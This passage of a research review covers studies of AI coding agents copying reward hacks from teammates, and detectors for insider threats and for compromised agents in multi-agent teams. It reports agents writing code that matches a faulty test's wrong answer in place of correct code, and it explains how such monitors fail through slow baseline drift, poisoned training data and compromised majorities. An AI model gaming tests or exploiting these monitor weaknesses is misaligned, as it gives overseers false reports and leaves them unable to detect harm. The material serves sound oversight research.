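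In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models on programming tasks with a flawed grader until the models learned to manipulate it. Exploiting a grading flaw to get a good score is called reward hacking. They then showed some of these models' code to agents without this training, presenting it as a teammate's earlier work. Claude Opus 4.7 used the same manipulation in 52% of its submissions when shown three examples and in 85% when shown ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 69 to 77% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. A different form of manipulation, which looked less like normal test code, spread much less.

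Hu and colleagues arranged agents in chains, where each agent read only passing code from the one before it. On hard tasks, manipulated code sometimes kept spreading after the trained model had left, and in one chain it became more common and its justifications became more persuasive.

Their mathematical model helps to explain why difficulty matters. Suppose that a small share x of the passing code is manipulated and each agent reads k examples of it. The chance that one of them is manipulated is about k × x. Let h be the probability that an agent which sees one such example copies the method, and u the probability that an agent which sees none solves the task honestly. In the next round, the manipulated share of passing code is then roughly

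new share ≈ (k × h / u) × x

The share grows if k × h is greater than u. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, k × h is 0.5. Manipulation would then die out on easy tasks that agents solve 80% of the time and spread on hard tasks that they solve 40% of the time, because hard tasks produce less honest code to dilute it.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the largest study of this kind, ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models. No honest code could pass in these experiments. The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked. At least 80% of that total ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

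Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, so correct code always failed a test. Agents were not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and were supposed to stop and explain why if the task was impossible. An honest agent could do that or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

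Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted or rejected depending on whether it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when the sentence was left out.

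Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone doesn't prove that agents were copying, because some problems may lead a whole team to cheat. Vaid therefore also wrote records for the agents to read, varying only the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
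|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat at all. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from cheating. Adding a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat and its label also cheated.

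Vaid offers two explanations for the copying: an accepted cheat works as permission, and it shows agents a method. Rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the method in the record as the only code that passes the faulty test, which agents could confirm by running the test themselves. The results suggest that both matter. Removing the labels reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents, so permission alone cannot explain the copying. But the sentence about acceptance was enough to make lone agents cheat without any example to copy. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of deleting a rejected cheat from the record.

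Cheating carried over to new work, but only within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove most of the effect, as long as nothing they read contains the cheat.

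To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, even though the networks again contained a planted cheater. How far cheating spreads evidently depends a great deal on the task.

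Warnings worked if they came early and through the right channel. In one test where the record had no labels, an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat. This cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. After the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record had almost no effect. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

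The cheat spread because teammates saw it, whereas a spy is safer if nobody sees what they do. Dismissing a spy ends their access, but removing the first cheater would leave behind its code and the agents that had read it. As in the attack on Hugging Face, anomaly detection could flag one of the few agents that behaved well. A search for duplicated code would have found nothing, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own version.

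Vaid's setting favoured cheating because honest work always failed. Most of the experiments also began with a cheat the researcher had planted, so they provide little evidence of how often a first cheat appears in practice. The differences between models also varied between studies. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but in Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat, and neither supports a general ranking of developers.

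### The missing comparison with a single agent

An attack that succeeds on a team might also have succeeded on a single agent. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish inherited effects, which would be much the same if the agents did not interact, from amplified effects, which the interaction makes more likely or more harmful. Of the 44 works they examined that evaluate the security of agent teams, 21 studied an inherited or amplified effect, but only six of those compared the team with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a team, or worked better on some teams than on others, but did not show that interaction between agents made the effect more likely or more harmful.

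A fair comparison gives one agent the same language model, tools, task and attack as the team. The researcher also runs both without the attack, because teams and single agents make different numbers of mistakes anyway. If T is the rate of harm in the team and S the rate for the single agent, then

amplification = (T with attack − T without) − (S with attack − S without)

Suppose a team causes harm in 40% of runs under attack and 10% of runs without one, while a single agent causes harm in 35% and 5%. The attack adds 30 percentage points in both cases, so the amplification is zero. A paper that reported only the 40% would wrongly suggest that using a team made the attack more harmful.

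*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o as a single agent with GPT-4o in teams of various designs on 100 harmful browser tasks. The single agent completed 10% of the tasks. A team in which an orchestrator divided the work among four specialists completed 31%, and one with two specialists completed 38%. The single agent refused 75% of the tasks at the planning stage, compared with 45% for the team with four specialists. A specialist that only clicks buttons or only fills in forms sees a harmless step without seeing what it is for.

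Other teams were safer than the single agent. When the orchestrator directed one general executor a step at a time, the team completed only 3% of the harmful tasks and did as well as the single agent on harmless ones. So the harm came from how the team divided its work, not simply from having more agents. In these tests the attacker was the user and every agent was honest, so the results show that dividing the work can weaken refusals but do not measure how much harm a malicious agent inside the team could add.

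Huang and colleagues also compared their teams with single agents. Teams without a bad member outscored a single agent by about five points on average, but teams with a bad member often did no better than a single agent, and sometimes did worse. An operator who cannot rule out a bad member may therefore lose the benefit of using a team.

Vaid's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of teammates, because they include agents that worked alone. In some conditions, though, the agent read a record written by the researcher instead of working with live teammates, so those conditions show only how agents react to what they believe a teammate did. Only the live teams and the networks show agents influencing one another over several rounds, and in those the researcher had less control over which agents saw what.

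Some attacks, such as collusion and vote rigging, require several agents, so comparing the team with a single agent makes no sense. Researchers should instead keep the team and change the relationship the attack depends on, for example by cutting the channel between two agents suspected of colluding. Yang and colleagues found 36 works that needed such a test and 12 that included one.

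## Detectors tested on employees' computer records

The team experiments measured how much harm a traitor does, but they provide much less evidence on whether an automated detector could find one insider among thousands of colleagues. The US defence research agency DARPA funded one of the few tests of this on a real company's records, in a programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS). *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes PRODIGAL, the detection system that the contractor SAIC and four universities built for the programme.

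### Invented insiders in a real company

Monitoring software on workstations at the company, whose name is secret, recorded the logins, file actions, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing of about 5,500 people. Each person produced roughly 1,000 records a day, or 5.5 million for the whole company. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) led by CERT then invented attacks based on known cases and added matching entries to the records of real employees. These additions affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (a user-day is everything one person did in one day). The red team released the answers only after the researchers had produced their results.

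In the main attack of the first two months, three employees agreed over email and instant messages to steal the company's technical files and start a rival firm. One persuaded the other two to find sensitive files and copy them to removable drives. The red team altered the records of 13 users on 98 user-days in September 2012 and the records of six users on 44 user-days in October.

ADAMS avoided a common weakness of such tests because its background activity was real. But the researchers had to assume that all of this activity was harmless, so flagging a genuine insider at the company would have counted as a false alarm. Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, acknowledge that they could not measure true precision or a true detection rate, only how well the detectors found what the red team had inserted.

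### Whom to compare a person with

PRODIGAL turned the records into more than 100 numbers, called features. A retired US intelligence officer helped choose them by working out what insiders do at a computer when they destroy, corrupt or steal information. Some features are counts, such as email attachments sent, print jobs and workstations logged on to. Others are ratios, which adjust for how busy a person is, such as the share of file actions that involve removable drives.

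Whether a count is unusual depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an engineer copies 40 files to a removable drive in one day. That is extreme for her if she usually copies five, but ordinary for her group if other engineers often copy 50. It is also ordinary for that day if the whole company is moving to new laptops, but a detector that compared people only with their own past would flag much of the staff.

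The researchers tried all three comparisons and report that the first, ranking each day among the same person's other days that month, worked best. In October, a detector called RPAD had a higher area under the ROC curve with this comparison than in its other versions, and it placed more malicious user-days near the top of its list. The September results were mixed. The table below shows three detectors' results on that month's data, which contained 98 malicious user-days.

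| Detector | Area under the curve | Malicious user-days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, compared with the person's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| RPAD, compared with everyone that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| "Ambitious leader" scenario | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

RPAD, short for relational pseudo-anomaly detection, creates fake user-days by drawing each feature's value separately from the real data. It then trains a classifier to tell the fakes from real days. The fakes contain combinations that ordinary work rarely produces, so a real day that resembles a fake is suspicious. These combinations matter a great deal. When the researchers dropped the 29 features that varied least, the area under the curve fell from 0.970 to 0.793.

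The third detector looks for one kind of plot, theft by a group with a leader. It adds each person's file activity to that of their instant-message contacts, so the leader stands out even if each member steals only a little. The researchers built it from published cases without knowing what the red team would do, and it happened to fit what the team did. It still ignored 33 of the 98 malicious days because they did not match its assumptions.

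An analyst who checked the 500 highest-ranked user-days would have found three malicious ones with the detector that had the largest area under the curve, and 43 with the detector that had the smallest. One likely reason is that everyone has a busiest day each month, so comparing people with their own past fills the top of the list with innocent people's busiest days.

### How a mixture of Gaussians finds unusual users

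Another of PRODIGAL's detectors estimates how common each user's pattern of activity is. Let x be the list of one user's feature values for a month. A Gaussian mixture model describes the whole workforce as a sum of k bell curves:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + wₖN(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each N is a bell curve in many dimensions with centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights w add up to 1. An algorithm fits the model by alternating between estimating how likely each user is to belong to each curve and adjusting the curves to match those estimates. The density p(x) is higher where there are more users, so the users with the lowest density are the most anomalous.

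Suppose a detector uses a single feature, the number of file actions per day. Office workers make up 80% of staff and average 10, with a standard deviation of 5. Engineers make up the other 20% and average 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The company average is 28, so a simple test of distance from the average would rate 100 as more unusual than 50. Under the mixture, the density is about 23 times lower at 50 than at 100, because 50 is too many for an office worker and too few for an engineer.

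A single mixture can leave gaps between its curves, which makes ordinary users who fall there look strange. PRODIGAL therefore fits many mixtures with varying numbers of curves, each to a different random resample of the users. It discards those that fit badly and averages the densities of the rest. The gaps fall in different places, so averaging tends to fill them in.

This ensemble had an area under the ROC curve of 0.970 in October, but it ranked the six altered users between 145th and 354th of 5,500, so an analyst who checked only its top 100 would have found none of them. A detector based on sequences of actions had an area of only 0.694 but ranked two of the six 31st and 65th.

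### What a lift of 65 means

Senator and colleagues' headline results are an area of 0.979 and a lift of 65 in the top 50 user-days. Young, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, define lift as the precision among the top k results divided by the precision expected from picking at random, which is the base rate. Rearranged, this gives

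precision in the top k = lift × base rate

With a base rate of 0.08%, a lift of 65 means a precision of 5.2%. About 95% of the 50 flags would be wrong, but 50 random user-days would contain an average of only 0.04 malicious ones.

The result tables roughly agree with the two headline figures. RPAD with the own-past comparison had an area of 0.979 in October, and two of its top 50 user-days were malicious in each month, a precision of 4%. In a list of 50, the difference between 4% and 5% is less than one user-day. The tables also contain better results than the headline figures. A detector that ranked users by the whole month reached an area of 0.981, and the ambitious-leader detector had nine hits in its top 50 in September (18% precision) and six in October (12%).

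Lift depends on the base rate, so comparing it between months is risky. In October, 44 of about 150,000 user-days were malicious, or 0.03%, so two hits in 50 gave a lift of more than 130. In September, two hits in 50 gave a lift of roughly 55 to 60, although the analyst's work was the same.

### Attacks the designers had not foreseen

When a scenario detector happens to match the red team's plot, its success is little evidence that it will detect the next plot. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (2014), Young, Memory and colleagues ran PRODIGAL on eight months of data containing 27 instances of 13 scenarios. Goldberg and colleagues extended the test to 16 months, with 54 instances of 28 scenarios, including logic bombs, the sale of login details and theft before a dismissal.

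The best detector changed from month to month, and so did the best comparison. A person's own past worked best in September and October 2012, but in December, February and March the best detector compared people with the rest of the company. Nobody could have known this in advance, so the researchers combined the detectors into an ensemble without using the answers:

1. Collect every user-day that any detector ranks in its top 1%. This is the consensus.
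2. Start with the detector whose scores correlate most closely with the consensus.
3. Average in the detector that correlates least with the current combination. Keep it unless the result agrees less well with the consensus.
4. Repeat until every detector has been kept or discarded.

The third step favours detectors that make different mistakes. Over 16 months the ensemble's area ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and averaged 0.85, close to the result of picking the best detector for each month in hindsight. Individual detectors were much less dependable. One that reached 0.97 in May 2013 averaged 85% of the ensemble's score over the whole period.

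The ensemble also had a larger area than the most relevant scenario detector in 36 of 40 comparisons. But scenario detectors often ranked a few matching days very high and missed the rest, which lowers the area. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the area may be a poor measure when an analyst needs only one good lead per attack, and say they used it for simplicity.

Some results were impressive by that more practical standard. In October 2012, each of the two groups of three conspirators added only about 0.5% to its members' normal activity. Out of about 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked one group's first malicious day 13th and the other's 17th. A rise in file activity over five consecutive days exposed them. An analyst working down the list would have reached both groups quickly and could then have checked whom the suspects had been messaging. However, the researchers identified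 the best detector only after they had seen the answers.

### A simulated company

Few researchers can use real records of employees' computer use. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), a review, found no comprehensive real-world dataset open to the public, and most of the recent studies it covered used synthetic data from CERT. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how they made synthetic data for ADAMS, partly to avoid the legal and privacy problems of real records.

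Their program simulates the staff of a large organisation over 500 days. Each simulated employee has friends, a manager, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and these influence one another. If colleagues lose their jobs, for example, an employee's satisfaction falls and he starts arriving late. In one scenario, such an employee then uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

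Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the program's settings ad hoc. They note that the simulated data can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use removable drives most, but cannot show that such users are more likely to be malicious, because the people who built the simulation decided whether they are. It also cannot show that unhappy staff who arrive late are dangerous. The simulated data was also far cleaner than the real records ADAMS used later.

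Researchers have nevertheless relied on the CERT data for more than a decade. Two popular versions are r4.2, with 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, and r5.2, with 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious (*Insight-LLM*, 2025). These base rates of 7% and 5% are far above the 0.2% in ADAMS. The detector from the earlier examples, with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, would have a precision of 58% in r4.2, but only 3% at the ADAMS rate.

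The attacks are also repetitive. According to *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026), the 99 insiders in r5.2 follow just four scenarios: data leakage, two kinds of intellectual property theft, and sabotage. *MambaITD* (2025) used 80% of its data for training and added synthetic examples of the rare attacks to that portion. A detector trained this way can learn the few scenarios and then be tested on the same ones, whereas PRODIGAL's designers did not know in advance which attacks to expect.

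### Why results on the CERT data may not transfer

The simulated employees behave in a limited number of ways. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the CERT data contain no social engineering and no record of an insider gathering files in stages before taking them out. They also lack the chat threads, project tickets and shared pages that modern offices produce in bulk. *Chimera* (2025) describes a newer dataset, ChimeraLog, in which language-model agents play the staff of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution and carry out 15 insider attacks. ChimeraLog also includes network traffic and system logs, which the CERT data lack. But it is simulated too, so a good result on it would not show how well a detector would work in a real company.

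Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe an insider detector that Google has run since 2018. They argue that random sampling made the harmless activity in the CERT data much more predictable than real work, so tests on it probably underestimate false alarms. Even on these data, published false alarm rates are often around 1%, which they consider unusable at Google's scale. A low false alarm rate also does not show that a detector finds insiders. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), a baseline built on a general-purpose text encoder raised only 0.42 false alarms a day on r4.2 but detected almost no insiders. The paper also wrongly describes the CERT data, which are simulated, as the records of a real enterprise and uses them to test whether its method works outside a simulation.

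The way researchers divide the data can also make a detector look better than it is. If they assign days to training and testing at random, the detector trains on days that come after ones it is tested on. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that this hides changes in behaviour that a working detector would face. *Insight-LLM* avoids the problem by training on data from 2010 and testing on data from the first half of 2011. In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) trained partly on the insiders' own innocent periods, which could include time after the attack, and chose the weights in their score to maximise performance on the test data. They fairly describe the work as a study of how signals behave rather than a measure of performance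 in use.

A detector can also do well by recognising unusual people instead of malicious days. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on text descriptions of innocent employees' days in r4.2. The score for a new day is the model's average surprise at each successive piece of text:

score = average of −log p(next piece of text | all the text before it)

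The detector scored text that included the employee's job and personality as well as the day's activity. Angdembay compared each insider's malicious days only with the same person's normal days. The area under the ROC curve was 0.684 when the score covered all the text and 0.851 when it covered only behaviour. The usual evaluation barely tests whether a detector can tell a person's malicious days from their normal ones, because more than 99% of its comparisons are between days from different people. Angdembay also had to correct the dataset's list of malicious days, so some earlier scores may be based on wrong labels.

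### Drift and slow attacks

Employees change projects, managers and habits, so a detector's model of normal behaviour goes out of date, a problem known as drift. The obvious remedy is to keep updating the model from recent records. The version that the PRODIGAL team set up for the company's security staff scored users every week against a baseline of the latest four weeks.

A detector that compares employees only with their own recent behavior can also miss an insider who changes slowly. Young, Memory and colleagues warn that people who turn malicious gradually can build a baseline that looks normal. Suppose an insider copies ten files a day and increases this by 10% every week. He never exceeds his average for the previous four weeks by more than about 26%, yet after half a year he is copying almost 120 files a day. Someone who was already stealing when the monitoring began doesn't need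 to increase gradually. The frauds in the 2012 study typically ran for years, so a four-week baseline would have come entirely from a period of fraud.

Detectors can look for slow attacks by watching several time scales at once, since a rise too gradual to notice from month to month can be obvious when compared with last year. Senator and colleagues expected this to make hiding harder. Their multi-scale detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.849 in October but 0.502 in September, no better than guessing, and ranked no malicious day in its top 1,000 in either month. ADAMS could not test the idea on slow attacks, because every red-team attack fitted within a calendar month. CERT has found that about a third of known insider scenarios last a month or longer.

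Ensembles of detectors also offer some protection, because they can compare a person with both his own past behavior and his colleagues. An insider who has slowly shifted his own baseline may still look unusual beside his colleagues. But averaging the detectors' scores can hide a strong alarm from one detector among low scores from the others. Averaging over a person's actions has the same problem. One action that scores 0.9 among nine that score 0.1 gives an average of 0.18, so an insider could hide it under routine work. Facade instead groups similar actions, takes the highest score in each group and adds these up.

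Analysts' feedback could correct a baseline that has come to include an attack as normal behavior. Goldberg and colleagues planned for security staff to review the highest-scoring user-days and report back, but they give no results from this feedback. Feedback has the same weakness as the baseline if an analyst marks a slow theft as ordinary work.

Facade deals with drift differently, representing each file by the people who have opened it and each employee by the colleagues they meet, review code with or share a manager with. It learns to tell real pairs of employee and file from random ones, then flags accesses that look mismatched. When an employee joins a new project, their colleagues change, and accessing the project's files soon looks normal without retraining.

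Google tested Facade with 15 employees who volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their usual work. At ten investigations a day in a workforce of more than 100,000, Facade would have found three or four of them. A model whose training data ended a year before the exercise performed about as well as a newly trained one at the very low false alarm rates that matter, although it still had current information about employees and files.

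Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to corrupt Facade's training data by adding the volunteers' attacks as normal activity. With up to four copies of each attack, Facade could still detect some of the attacks by flagging one event in 100,000. With up to 16 copies, it had to flag one in 10,000, and with 256 or more it did worse than chance. An insider could therefore train the detector to accept an action, but would have to repeat it many times, and the first attempt would still score as highly suspicious.

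The volunteers were told to look outside their normal work, which is what Facade detects. It cannot spot an employee who steals files from their own project, and the fraudsters in the case records mostly misused access that their jobs required. Facade also discards alarms when several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time, on the assumption that an attacker can rarely recruit more than one person. That assumption would be dangerous for AI agents, since hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. Kantchelian and colleagues do not apply Facade to AI agents, because agents have no meetings, managers or code reviews that would show who their colleagues are.

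## Detectors tested on teams of AI agents

Facade does not suit AI agents, but these agents leave traces that employees don't. A monitor can read all their messages and tool calls. If the operator runs the language model on its own machines, a monitor can also record the model's internal numbers as it writes. Researchers have built detectors that use each of these traces. As with PRODIGAL, the results depend heavily on what a detector compares an agent with, such as its teammates, earlier runs or a list of permitted actions.

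### Messages between agents

Many detectors treat the team as a graph, with agents as points and communication channels as links. A text encoder turns each agent's message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. A graph neural network then combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours and gives the agent a suspicion score. G-Safeguard (2025) learns from labelled examples of attacks, while BlindGuard (2025), an anomaly detector, trains only on runs without an attack.

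A single vector for a whole message can miss a few harmful words in an otherwise ordinary reply. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore built XG-Guard, which also scores individual words. Like BlindGuard, it trains only on clean discussions. It works in five steps:

1. Turn each message, and each word in it, into a vector.
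2. Mix in information from the agents that send messages to this one, while keeping the agent's own vectors so that its neighbours don't drown them out.
3. Average the results over all agents to get the theme of the discussion, once for messages and once for words.
4. Score each agent by its distance from each theme.
5. Put the two scores on a common scale and combine them: total = message score + c × word score.

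The weight c measures how well the two kinds of score agree across the discussion. Suppose an agent has a message score of 1.5 and a word score of 2. Its total is 2.7 if c is 0.6, but 0.7 if the scores mostly disagree and c is −0.4.

Averaging over the team works only if most members are honest. Suppose the honest agents in a team of eight all write much the same message, and the compromised agents all write another at a distance of 1 from it. With three compromised agents, the theme lies three eighths of the way towards their message. The honest agents are then 0.375 from the theme and the compromised ones 0.625, so the detector correctly ranks the compromised agents as more suspicious. With five compromised agents, the distances swap and the detector ranks the honest agents as more suspicious. A compromised majority can happen in practice, since most of the agents on OpenAI's message board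 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents linked in a chain, a tree, a star or at random. The attacks altered agents' instructions, their tools' output or their memories. XG-Guard's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1, compared with 0.56 to 0.94 for BlindGuard and 0.95 to 1 for G-Safeguard, which had the advantage of training on labelled attacks. XG-Guard can also show which words raised an agent's score, such as "find the personal details", although it sometimes highlights punctuation marks.

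XG-Guard scores the agents, then cuts the links of the three with the highest scores. In a team of eight with no attacker, this rule would cut off three harmless agents every time. Pan and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate.

A detector that ranks agents better does not always prevent more harm. In randomly linked teams answering commonsense questions, XG-Guard had an area under the curve of 0.91 and BlindGuard 0.75, yet with either defence 25% of agents were giving malicious or incorrect answers after three rounds, compared with 38% without any defence. Some of that 25% may be honest mistakes, which this measure also counts.

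### Activations inside the model

An attacker can mislead a team of agents with a false claim that reads like any other sentence. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, a detector for such attacks that examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and ignores the wording.

AcMAS takes the vector of activations from the model's last layer at the end of each response. Before using it, the operator runs the team on innocent tasks, scales each of these vectors to length 1, and averages them into a profile of normal work, μ. If h is the scaled vector of a new response, then

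score = 1 − h · μ

The product h · μ is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions, so the score rises as a response departs from normal work. AcMAS flags the agent if the score exceeds 0.12. The profile needs no examples of attacks, but Xu and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose this threshold.

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard isolate a flagged agent from the team. AcMAS instead moves the agent's activations, a, towards the profile and has it write the response again:

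corrected a = a + λ × (μ − a)

The strength λ is (score − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), limited to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.20 gives a λ of 0.35, so the activations move about a third of the way to the profile. At scores of 0.35 or more, the profile replaces them completely.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS with four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V3. The teams had 8 to 80 agents, up to 40% of them compromised. The attacks planted misleading text in prompts, tool output and memories. AcMAS caught 93 to 95% of compromised agents, with false alarm rates of 4 to 6%. It did almost as well in asynchronous teams, where each agent starts when its task is ready instead of waiting for the next round.

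The graph detectors did much worse in asynchronous teams. BlindGuard flagged 37 to 42% of compromised agents there and 52 to 56% of innocent ones, so a flagged agent was less likely to be compromised than an unflagged one. These detectors were built for teams that communicate in rounds, and they rely on a regular pattern of messages that asynchronous teams don't produce.

Correcting agents also preserved more of the team's work than isolating them. In one test, five specialist agents answered questions that required several steps, such as finding a document and then drawing a conclusion from it. Isolating flagged agents with G-Safeguard reduced the share of tasks the team finished from 96% to 68%, because no other agent could do their steps. Correcting them with AcMAS kept the share at 96%, and the team's answers were nearly as accurate as without an attack.

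The reason correction works so well is unclear. In one example, an agent's poisoned memory contains the false claim that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England. After correction, the team answers that he was born in South Africa. An average of activations from other tasks can't contain his birthplace, so the answer presumably came from the model's training. The method might do much worse when the truth appears only in the document that the attacker altered, as with a company's own sales figures.

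AcMAS also depends on the team continuing to do similar work. When Xu and colleagues built the profile from commonsense questions and then gave the team tasks that involved tools, the false alarm rate was 100%. It was still 100% after they added 100 benign examples of the new work to the 100 old ones, and fell to 7% only after they added 300. Discarding the old profile and building a new one takes 50 to 100 examples, but someone has to notice that the work has changed and make sure the new examples are benign.

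Operators can use AcMAS only with models whose activations they can read, which excludes most commercial models. Xu and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could shift the profile gradually. In round-based teams, AcMAS updates its profile from agents it has classified as normal, so an attack it misses can become part of the profile. Google found the same weakness in Facade when it mixed repeated attacks into the training data.

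### How an attack spreads

An agent deceived by a malicious teammate can mislead others even after that teammate is gone. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call such agents infected and treat them separately from the original attackers. In their experiments, attack success was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for manipulated tools when they defended only against the attackers instead of against both groups.

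Their detector, INFA-Guard, examines an agent's latest message, how it changed since the previous round, and the average of its messages so far. It then estimates separately how likely the agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. It also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, the detector pays a penalty for calling an agent infected when none of its neighbours looks suspicious:

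penalty = I × (1 − A)² × (1 − N)²

Here I is the estimated probability that the agent is infected, A is the highest probability that any neighbour is an attacker, and N is the highest probability that any neighbour is infected. With I = 0.8, A = 0.1 and N = 0.2, the penalty is about 0.41. If A rises to 0.9 because one neighbour is very likely an attacker, the penalty drops to about 0.005. The penalty should reduce false alarms about isolated agents, provided that the graph contains every route by which agents influence one another. An agent misled by a file in shared storage might have no suspicious neighbour.

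INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from infected agents' replies. In teams of randomly linked GPT-4o-mini agents, this cut the share of misled agents after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1% for tool attacks and from 59.3% to 23.3% for misleading prompts. It also worked in teams of 20 and 50 agents without retraining. However, the copy has the same role, memory and tools as the agent it was copied from, so a team of specialists could lose the replaced agent's skill, and a team that votes could count one agent's opinion twice.

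*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find where an attack began. It builds a graph with a point for each agent in each round and links the points between which messages and memories travelled. A small, fast network picks out the most suspicious responses. A language model trained for the purpose starts from those responses and moves from point to point, reading the messages, memories and tool output at each, until it decides to stop. A second model then judges which points are harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.

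In the three-agent software team described at the start, PropGuard should trace the coder's installation of the package back through the shared memory to the researcher's web page. It would then repair only the source, for example by deleting the note, and rerun every later step that depended on it. In Yan and colleagues' tests, also on GPT-4o-mini teams, PropGuard reduced the share of agents misled by tool attacks in randomly linked teams from 48.3% to 7.3%. The team as a whole resisted 96.7% of these attacks when PropGuard repaired the source, and 86.7% when it only cut off suspected agents.

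A discussion is easy to rerun, but rerunning the coder's step would not uninstall the package or recall data the package had already sent out. PropGuard's models and the model that cleans up replies in INFA-Guard must also read text that the attacker wrote. Pan and colleagues warn that using a language model as a guard gives attackers another target.

### Questioning a suspect

AgentXposed (Yan and colleagues, 2025) profiles agents with HEXACO, a model of six personality traits, and then questions suspects using an approach inspired by the Reid technique, an American police interrogation method. One version removes an agent that it judges to be malicious, and another tries to guide the agent back to the task.

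Two other research groups tested AgentXposed against their own detectors, and it did poorly in both comparisons. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, the version that removes agents lowered the share of misled agents from 59.3% to 49.0% on commonsense questions but raised it from 18.0% to 35.7% on school maths problems. Yan and colleagues also found more misled agents on maths problems with AgentXposed in all four team layouts. This may be because it removed honest agents whose correct answers would have helped the others.

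The tests may be unfair to AgentXposed, which is designed to detect agents that hide their intentions. An agent that has picked up a false fact from its memory has nothing to hide and can answer every question sincerely. Questioning people has a similar limit, since an employee tricked into helping an outsider won't show the strain of lying. But people have some continuity of character, while an agent's personality profile depends largely on its model and instructions, and an attacker can leave both unchanged.

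### Decoy tools and planted credentials

Security staff have long planted fake files and passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gives AI agents three fake tools with names such as "system_admin_console" and plants five fake credentials, including a password and an access key. Before each tool runs, the system also compares the details of the call with a list of approved values, such as the bank accounts to which an agent may send money.

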